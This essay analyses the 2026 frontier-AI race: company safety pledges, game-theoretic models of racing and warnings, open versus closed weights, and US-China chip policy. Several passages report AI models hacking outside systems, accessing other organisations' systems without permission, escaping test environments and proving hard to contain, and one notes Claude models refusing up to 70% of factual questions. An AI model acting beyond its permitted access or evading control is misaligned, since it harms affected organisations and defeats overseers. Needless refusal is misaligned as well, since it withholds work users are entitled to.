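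*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The same day, OpenAI launched products that let AI work more independently, and the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI already had people who could spot the problem but lacked a way to make executives act on their warnings. The accord's board committee is meant to provide that.

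### Audits without a speed limit

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race because it has no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. In his model, the accord doesn't change the number of rivals, the prize, or the advantage of arriving early, so a company gains as much from speed as before.

Audits might still push companies to spend more on safety. The table shows what happens in Gan's model if every company does so.

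| Computing power spent on safety | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe in the race | Chance of catastrophe under a common speed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Companies speed up as they become safer, because a month's delay then removes less danger. They also speed up if audits make safety work more productive. If safety knowledge grew 25% faster and companies kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But companies respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%, and about a quarter of the improvement is lost.

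In the last row of the table, companies have no computing power left to serve customers. Gan's model allows this because it leaves out income from customers during the race. Real companies need that income, so they would probably give up less of the safety gain.

Gan also acknowledges that the model does not measure how well the oversight works. An audit could slow a company directly if it found a serious fault and the board refused to continue until engineers had fixed it. The accord requires companies to fix problems, but not to stop training while they do. Audits could also help make a speed limit possible, since companies would need a way to check that their rivals were obeying it.

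### Releases and evaluators after the pledges

Releases did not visibly slow in the autumn. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October. Google gave selected users access to Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Artificial Analysis counted Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks, so all four Google models came out after Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay.

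This shows that the companies kept releasing models, but it is weak evidence about how fast they were developing new ones. Training and testing a frontier model takes months, so the companies had probably begun work on most of these models before September. If development slowed that month, release dates might not reflect it until 2027.

Companies kept their promises about evaluators sooner. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential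 information and ask for delays.

Amodei considers embedded evaluators key to verifying any promise to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports this, because companies can keep to a slower pace only if they learn quickly enough that a rival has broken it. But an evaluator who checks safety practices does not necessarily tell competitors how far the next model has progressed. A request to delay publication could also leave rivals uninformed just when they need to know. Evaluators make a verified slowdown more feasible, but they can verify compliance with a speed limit only once one has been agreed.

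### Slower release and slower development

Anthropic was more specific about speed in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He also announced steps that Anthropic would take alone. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported that these steps included delaying training, which slows development as well as release.

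Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

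In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day waiting period far too short, and compares it to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total 84 days. The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models would continue the research in the meantime. Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days, which would total 360 to 540 days over six generations.

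The training delay is a larger step, but Anthropic may have given up little by it. In Gan's baseline, a company that arrives six weeks after two level rivals has a 31% chance of winning the prize instead of 33%, and its expected winnings fall by about 4%. Slowing down also raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 4%, so the company comes out roughly even. The same is true of any small delay from the racing equilibrium, where each company has already chosen the speed that suits it best. A short delay therefore does not show that a company would sacrifice much for safety.

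The delay counts against the idea that Anthropic sees the race as so close and so decisive that it can't spare six weeks. Investors did not seem alarmed either. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, and they would probably have fallen if shareholders had believed that a six-week delay could ruin the company. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and investors may have been pleased for other reasons, such as a lower risk of strict regulation.

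The company may also have had worrying results from its own models. Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader at the safety threshold slows down if the danger is high enough, whatever its rival does. Anthropic's delay fits that prediction, but it also fits an ordinary engineering decision to fix one model before training the next.

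Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Withholding a model can protect the public from misuse without slowing development, because the company can still use the model for research. It also stops rivals from distilling the model. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, then launched a model of the same class for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). During the roughly two months in between, Anthropic could still use Mythos Preview itself.

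Longer gaps between development and release could even make joint pacing harder, because developers could more easily build up a secret lead. The July attack on Hugging Face began in a test, which shows that a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it.

### Other reasons to hold back

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for pacing. A limit that binds everyone would help the leader keep its lead. This motive explains Amodei's proposal for industry-wide limits better than it explains the training delay, which binds only Anthropic. It also doesn't explain why Musk agreed, since his company was behind, but he had a different selfish reason, because a slower leader is easier to catch. Since both the leader and its followers could gain from a slowdown, their calls for one are weak evidence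 of what they believe.

Anthropic's Amodei argues that his company should stay in front because a leading company can draw its competitors into a "Race to the Top", in which talented recruits choose careful companies and rivals then copy those companies' practices. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a leading company encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices. He adds that, by Amodei's account, a company can set a good example from second place. If so, safety alone is a weaker reason to come first.

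Share offerings gave Anthropic and OpenAI reasons to talk about safety. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing how the company could become worth more than $2 trillion. A company that warns investors about a risk is harder to sue if the harm later occurs. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own offering until it could make confident safety decisions. Staying private may protect those decisions from shareholder pressure, but it does not slow development. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding, which could pay for faster development.

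Politics also mattered. The September essay came about seven weeks before the midterm elections, when some members of Congress wanted urgent action on AI and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a compulsory pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If so, a company would have reason to sign a voluntary accord even if it expected no safety benefit.

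Liability could lead to similar behaviour. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed AI laws. Under that standard, an outside audit would help a company defend itself in court. This could explain why a company concerned only with money would accept evaluators, but not why it would postpone training.

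Government review could also delay a release. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that in June 2026 Trump created a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that a White House meeting in August produced a new voluntary framework. If a model comes out a month late, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the developer chose to be careful or was waiting for officials.

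### Followers that take precautions

Some trailing developers have taken precautions that reduced their models' capabilities. Moonshot was behind the leading American companies when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, but it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

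The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. The new model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot then made the new model's weights public on 4 November, so it cannot withdraw the model or monitor how people use it. Filtering the training data is more important for such a model because users who run it themselves can remove many other safeguards.

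Moonshot's decision shows that followers do not always cut safety to catch up, but not that Moonshot would accept a large loss for safety. Most customers do not buy a model for its hacking skills, so the lower score may have lost the company few sales. Moonshot may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers or avoid trouble with regulators. These motives are consistent with second place being valuable, because a company that can sell a slightly weaker model has a business and a reputation to protect.

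Zhipu, another Chinese follower in a broadly similar position, made the opposite choice about hacking skills and tried to copy those of Anthropic's Fable model.

Leading developers have had safety failures too. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic and OpenAI were at or near the front, and Meta was further back. These reports cannot show whether leading or following is more dangerous, because a company that monitors its models closely and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that does neither.

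## What developers publish and what they keep back

What a developer publishes is another clue to how much it thinks a lead is worth. A company that saw little advantage in being ahead would have little reason to hide its discoveries, while one that expected first place to bring lasting dominance would avoid helping its rivals. Most companies are open about some things and secretive about others. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and the answer may differ for each of the four main things a developer can release:

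- Methods are the ideas and techniques behind a model. A rival can use them to build its own next model.
- Weights are the finished model. A rival can run and adapt it, but learns less about how to build a better one.
- Safety findings cover dangers that a company has discovered and ways to prevent them.
- Facts about internal capability include what unreleased models can do. From these a rival can judge how far behind it is.

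Secrecy is ambiguous evidence of how much a company cares about winning, because a company may also hide something to prevent misuse or avoid embarrassment. Openness is ambiguous too, because a company could publish a great deal and still care very much about winning. Bostrom (2017) points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that companies do open research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the skill they need to keep up with the state of the art.

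### From open papers to closed models

Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI and others then used it to compete with Google. Language models were not yet a valuable product at the time, so Google had less reason to expect that publishing would hurt its business.

OpenAI made a different choice with GPT-2 in February 2019. It described the model in a paper but released only a small version, because it feared people would use the largest one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the largest in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Fear of misuse explains the delay better than a wish to protect OpenAI's lead, because the method was public from the start and the delay did little to protect that lead.

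When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept back both the weights and the method. The technical report gave test scores but not the model's size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons. By then ChatGPT had become a successful product, and Google was trying to catch up.

Google became more secretive as well. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which summarises a *Financial Times* report, describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One of them said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, managers blocked some papers completely, including ones with sensitive information about Google's Gemini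 models. Google DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year.

The embargo suggests that Google thought a lead of a few months was worth protecting. Its plan to publish eventually suggests that it did not expect every such discovery to decide the race. Some of the secrecy had little to do with keeping a lead. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company also held back research showing that its models performed worse than others, and research exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Publishing the research on its models' weaker performance would have hurt Google's reputation without teaching rivals much about how to build a better model.

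As of August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally kept the weights of their most advanced models private (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). OpenAI and Google have released the weights of weaker models (gpt-oss and Gemma, respectively). This lets them compete for customers who want to run a model themselves, and it poses little risk to the developers' lead.

### Whether trailing companies are more open

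If companies are secretive mainly to protect a lead, the ones that are behind should be more open, and several are. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after launching it. Mistral released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) describes it as a challenge to Chinese dominance in open weights. Amazon presented its open model Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese ones, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

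A trailing company gives up less than a leader would by releasing its weights, because the leaders already have better models. It may also gain customers who would not pay for the second-best closed model. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research argues that if Western technology giants build only closed systems, developers and businesses will turn to open weights (quoted in 鲍, *Meta开源最强AI模型，扎克伯格向OpenAI和Anthropic发起挑战*). Amazon may have another motive, since customers who adopt a free model may rent Amazon's computers to run it.

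But other companies have kept their best models closed while they were behind. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Google had lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic and that its Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines. Google still did not open its best models. Alibaba had released many open-weight models, but it kept the weights of its new flagship private in November, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

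Meta had released its Llama models openly since 2023, but it launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta hoped to release later versions openly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at launch, with a promise five days later to open them |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, a small model for laptops | Open |
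| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta would not say whether it would open them |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open |

Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, thinks Muse Spark Open is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training (Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). If so, Meta released the weights about ten weeks after the model first came out, and three days after launching a better closed one. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. A desire to protect its lead could also explain this practice.

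Meta also had commercial reasons to open the older model. In *Meta Reopens Its Models*, Patience (2026) interprets the August releases as a way for Meta to get its AI onto hardware it does not control. Lambert observes that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and performance, even when the Chinese models come out first. This makes second place more valuable for an American company than a ranking by ability alone would suggest.

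Developers can also earn money directly from open weights. Companies that earn more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta to deploy Muse Spark Open. According to Lambert, other developers of open models use similar terms to get a share of the revenue when someone else sells access to their model.

The EU's AI Act gives Meta a reason to open some models but not its best. Kitson explains that the Act exempts open-source models from certain documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risks. A company that opened a model powerful enough to pose such risks would therefore give up exclusive control of it without getting the exemption.

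Being behind does not reliably make a company open. In November Artificial Analysis gave the standard version of Meta's Muse Wonder 44 points on its Intelligence Index, 21 fewer than Claude Fable 5.2 (*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about half as far behind the top closed models, yet Moonshot released its weights and Meta did not. On older benchmarks, though, Lambert places Muse Wonder behind only Claude Opus 5.5, and Meta's secrecy would be easier to explain if it is near the front.

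The three leaders are more consistent, in that none publishes the weights of its best models. This fits the idea that they value their leads, but they also sell access to those models and would lose some of that income by releasing the weights, even if the race had no final prize.

### If every company published everything at once

In Gan's model, companies race because each can get ahead of the others and bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan shows that both reasons disappear if every company immediately publishes everything it discovers about improving capabilities. The companies then share one frontier, and any discovery advances them all.

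Suppose one of three companies does enough extra research to bring the shared frontier forward by a month. Its rivals arrive a month sooner too, so its chance of winning the prize is still one in three. It gains only the monthly discount rate, *r* = 0.25%, from waiting a month less. But the extra research makes the whole industry more dangerous, so the company has to count the full increase in hazard, *V*, and not just a third of it. It does best to stop where

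*V* = *r*,

which is also where a common rule would stop. With separate frontiers, it would stop only where *V* was 8.3%.

In Gan's baseline, complete publication reduces the share of computing power used for capability research from 50% to 0.06%, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

Gan identifies three ways in which real releases differ from the model. Companies delay publication, which gives them a head start in the meantime, and they keep some research private. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whose response the model leaves out.

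At Gan's baseline contest sensitivity, a company six months ahead of two level rivals has a 44% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. Google DeepMind's embargo could therefore be very valuable to the company if the withheld discovery gave it a full six-month lead. The advantage would be smaller if rivals made the same discovery in the meantime.

Releasing weights is even further from Gan's ideal, because it gives rivals a finished model but lets the developer keep the methods behind its next one secret. Complete publication would also need enforcement. If every other company published everything, one that secretly kept its own discoveries could use all of theirs and get ahead.

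### When openness narrows the gap

Bostrom took a less favourable view of openness. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good for both present and future generations, but warned that openness about source code, science and possibly capability could make the competition closer around the time advanced AI arrives. The winner might then be unable to use any safety method that delayed its work or limited performance.

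The two analyses differ because companies can get ahead of their rivals in Bostrom's but not in Gan's. If publication brings rivals closer together but each can still win with one last unpublished advance, they have a strong reason to rush.

In the Armstrong model, which Bostrom helped develop, openness makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity (how much a team loses by coming second) by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. This is because the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, Δ/*e*. At an enmity of 0.5, a release that cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the risk of disaster from 60% to 80%. But followers who can use the leader's technology also lose less by coming second. If the release halved enmity as well, to 0.25, the risk would stay at 60%.

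Publishing a finding late in a race could therefore be more dangerous than publishing it early, because it may close the gap without giving the losers much time to benefit. This is an inference from the model, and nobody has tested it on real developers.

These race models leave out another risk of open weights, misuse by people outside the race. Like Moonshot, Meta cannot monitor or withdraw copies that people have downloaded. It gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training to help it resist misuse without separate filters, and advised users to add their own filters. The training makes misuse harder, but someone with the weights can undo at least some of it by retraining the model.

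Mark Zuckerberg emphasises the opposite danger. In an essay in August, he warned that if a few people, companies or governments controlled superintelligence, everyone else would be worse off (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). Open weights could limit the power of whoever came first by giving others something similar, but only if the released model is close to the best one. Two months after the essay, Meta kept its own best model closed. As Kitson points out, Zuckerberg had also suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret.

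The same essay defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". A company that is behind gains more from being free to learn from rivals' models, so Meta had a commercial interest in this principle too.

### Warnings that help a rival

Safety findings can reveal a developer's progress, though they seem like the easiest thing to share because every company benefits if all of them avoid a disaster. When Anthropic warned in April 2026 about the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, rivals also learned that it had built a model with those skills. Altman called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing".

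*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this episode to introduce a model of when companies will issue warnings. Soon after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded its programme for giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools. But the programme had existed since February, and Ding acknowledges that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. A clearer example of a rival responding to news of progress is OpenAI's work in mathematics. The company reported that, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

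In Ding's model, a company has found proof that its AI has a dangerous capability. The company is either advanced or less advanced, and an advanced company has a valuable lead that its rival could still close. If the company issues a warning, others can protect themselves, but its rival may speed up in response. An advanced company loses more if the rival speeds up. The rival wants to do so only if it thinks the company is likely enough to be advanced.

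For example, suppose half of the companies with such a finding are advanced, and the rival speeds up if it thinks a company is more than 40% likely to be advanced. If the rival speeds up, an advanced company loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 0.5. Preparing a warning lowers a company's payoff by between 0 and 5, with every amount equally likely, and issuing it raises the payoff by 1.

If the rival never reacted to warnings, advanced companies would warn as often as others. Half of all warnings would then come from advanced companies, so the rival should react. If the rival always reacted, only less advanced companies would warn, so the rival should not react. In equilibrium, the rival reacts to some warnings, just often enough that 40% of all warnings come from advanced companies. The table applies Ding's formulas to this example and to one where the benefit of warning is twice as large.

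| | Benefit of 1 | Benefit of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced company issues a warning | 12% | 24% |
| Less advanced company issues a warning | 18% | 36% |
| Chance that a warning comes from an advanced company | 40% | 40% |
| Rival speeds up after a warning | 20% | 40% |
| A dangerous finding makes the rival speed up | 3% | 12% |

Advanced companies stay silent more often because they have more to lose. If a government paid companies for warnings and so doubled the benefit of giving one, it would get twice as many warnings, but the rival would speed up four times as often. The government could easily miss the change in the rival's behavior because the warnings would come from the same mix of companies as before.

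Voluntary warnings still make an accident less likely on balance if a company's only reason to warn is to reduce the risk of an accident that would also hurt it. Such a company warns only when the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. Paying companies to warn removes this guarantee, because they may then warn for the money. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel to public warnings can make the rival less likely to speed up after each public warning.

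The result holds only if the rival can still catch up. If it could not, news of the company's progress would discourage the rival, which would give advanced companies a reason to announce their findings. A company that believed it had already won might therefore be more open than one with a lead of a few months.

### What rivals share about safety

Rival developers have worked together on safety, mostly by sharing things that reveal little about their next models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. The companies relaxed some of the usual safeguards to make this possible. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its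 own o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more mistakes.

Both companies let a competitor publish faults in their products, the kind of research Google DeepMind had reportedly held back. But neither gave the other its weights, training methods or unreleased models. Competition also continued outside the exercise. In early August 2025, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but would still allow access for safety testing.

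Companies have also shared safety methods. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that people can catch some misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and urged developers to avoid training methods that would make this reasoning less informative. Companies can share this advice without helping a rival build a stronger model. The paper does not bind any company, and one that followed it might have to give up the best way to improve a model if that method made the model's reasoning harder to read.

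The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provides a more regular channel. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They do not publish this information, so outsiders cannot tell how much they exchange.

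The Forum is confidential, but its members compete with one another, so a company that reports a worrying new capability there informs the companies most likely to speed up in response. Ding's model suggests that members would readily share a flaw that affects everyone's models, but would be slower to report a danger that only the most advanced model could pose. Embedded evaluators, who don't work for a competitor, could learn of such a danger, but their agreement with the company would determine whether they could warn anyone. All the Forum's members in 2025 were American, so a warning shared only there would not have reached Moonshot or Mistral, whose models anyone can download.

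## How governments treat the prospect of coming second

American officials often talk about AI as if second place were worthless. Their spending and export decisions are less consistent with that belief, and China's government seems to have partly different goals.

### What American officials say and fund

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, with the goal of global dominance. The administration wrote that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. It did not define winning as building AGI first. It planned to win by removing regulations, speeding up data centre construction and exporting American AI to allies. A country that came second would lose influence and sales but would still have an AI industry.

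Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Three months later, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and Americans could end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. Tan's "suicide region" depends on the same two beliefs, that the rival will not stop and that second place is worth almost nothing.

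Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also put speed first in a January 2026 strategy for military AI. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and wanted the armed forces to have new models within 30 days of their public release. But Graylin says security accreditation can take more than 12 months, and cites reports that the military planned recent operations in Iran with a 20-month-old Claude model. A lead of a few months over China in public models would probably have made little difference to those operations.

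The US government has mostly left frontier development to private companies. In 2024, Rendall and colleagues recount, a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The administration also compared its Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, to the Manhattan Project, but that mission aims to apply AI to scientific research. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million is about 0.1% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. A government that expected the winner to take everything would probably fund more of the development itself, unless it thought companies were already spending enough.

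### Selling chips to a rival

Controls on AI chips cost American companies sales, and the United States has tightened and loosened them several times.

| Date | US decision on chips for China |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips |
| April 2025 | Stops sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China |
| July and August 2025 | Allows H20 sales again, in return for 15% of the revenue |
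| December 2025 | Agrees to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved customers, in return for 25% |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese use of American chips in other countries' data centres |

In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the H20 chip sales to China by saying he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack". This reasoning makes sense if the prize is a large share of a lasting market, but not if the prize is AGI and the loser gets nothing, because the United States would then be helping its rival catch up in exchange for a modest fee.

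The November rule fits the idea of a race better. It aims to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting chips in other countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing requirements, Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. But the H200 remained on sale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

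Some of the inconsistency comes from disagreement within the government. The Commerce Department normally writes export rules, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one. Bessent had openly disagreed with Lutnick about chip restrictions, although he later played this down. Congress has often wanted tighter controls than the president has. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to extend export controls to remote access.

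More surprisingly, China's government required companies to get approval before buying the H200. In the spring, Graylin cited remarks by Lutnick suggesting that Nvidia had not sold any to China. In November, Bessent still spoke of a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips. If China's leaders thought a decisive prize was months away, they would probably let their companies buy every good chip on offer.

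Chinese companies themselves seem more eager for American chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting such chips "huge, really huge".

### Whether China wants the same prize

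In 2017, the Chinese government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its recent policy puts more weight on using AI throughout the economy. The "AI+" plan of August 2025 calls for more than 70% of the country to use AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The plan also supports open-source development.

Graylin compares the United States and China to players in a stag hunt, with the United States chasing the stag, a superintelligence that could give it permanent dominance, while China collects hares by putting ordinary AI into factories, hospitals and phones. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users, and people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. Graylin thinks China's open models result more from commercial competition than from a state plan. For example, Alibaba released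 Qwen to attract cloud customers, and DeepSeek released its models to attract researchers.

China's interest in adoption could also come from a shortage of chips. A country that cannot train the largest models has good reason to get as much as it can from smaller ones, and might join a race to superintelligence once it had the chips. China's reluctance to buy H200s is only partial evidence against this explanation, because the country may be giving up some speed now so that the United States cannot cut off its chip supply later. That would make sense if China expected a long contest.

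Some of China's conduct does look like preparation for such a contest. In 2024 the government set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Anthropic says that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that its strategists hope AI will help them overtake American forces. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's ultimate goal was superintelligence.

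Alibaba's ambitions may not be the government's. Rendall and colleagues find that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. A secret Chinese project could exist, but the public evidence suggests that the government wants to be strong in AI and independent of American suppliers, not that it expects to lose everything if an American company builds AGI first.

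### The case for a long lead

Anthropic's essay argues that democracies need a long lead over China, and describes two possible versions of 2028.

| | Long American lead | Close competition |
|---|---|---|
| US policy | Blocks chip smuggling, remote access and distillation | Leaves these open or loosens controls |
| Gap between the best models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| World market | Mostly American AI | Cheap Chinese AI spreads, especially in poorer countries |
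| Cybersecurity | Democracies fix weaknesses before China can exploit them | Chinese hackers get into more critical systems |

The argument depends on what each side could do during the gap. If a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, China's government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone fixed the flaws it found. More capable AI could also do the work of police and censors. Authoritarian governments have always needed people for repression, and some of those people may refuse.

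Anthropic also expects close competition to make both sides less careful. A long lead would give companies time for safety tests and make governments less afraid to regulate. Amodei says American companies can slow down only by the length of their lead, so a long lead would also allow a delay of a year or two.

Anthropic believes such a lead is possible because China is short of chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Companies with more computing power can run more experiments, so an advantage in chips could also help them discover better methods.

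Anthropic warns in the essay that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, so the company isn't arguing that the first to arrive wins everything. But it also predicts "a durable lead in AI itself" as AI helps build its successors, which is close to the argument for a decisive strategic advantage. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the question, since the policies it recommends would weaken its cheaper Chinese competitors.

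The main danger in Anthropic's plan is how China might react. Bauschard argues that a large American lead could look to China like "a closing window". If Chinese leaders expected the lead to become permanent, they might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects while they still could.

This problem becomes more serious the faster AI improves. If the research that AI can do doubled every month, extending a four-month lead to 12 months would raise the leader's advantage from 16-fold to about 4,000-fold. The longer lead would let the United States be far more careful, but China would also have a much stronger reason to prevent it.

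Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this would lead to war. Both countries have nuclear weapons, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. But they think a state might risk war if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes many of the world's advanced chips, so a crisis over the island could also become one over AI.

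A gap of one or two years might therefore be safer than a gap of two months once it exists, but creating it might be dangerous. Anthropic says a large lead would make it easier to get China to cooperate on safety. That is plausible if China expects to benefit from American AI, but much less so if it expects the United States to use its lead to keep China weak.

### The case that neither side wins decisively

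Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* that neither the United States nor China is likely to win decisively. The countries have different strengths, so there may be no single contest to win. The United States has the best models and far more computing power. China has a huge manufacturing base, and Graylin notes that it accounts for 54% of the world's newly installed industrial robots. Bauschard points out that a fleet of drones requires minerals, factories and trained soldiers, not just a better model.

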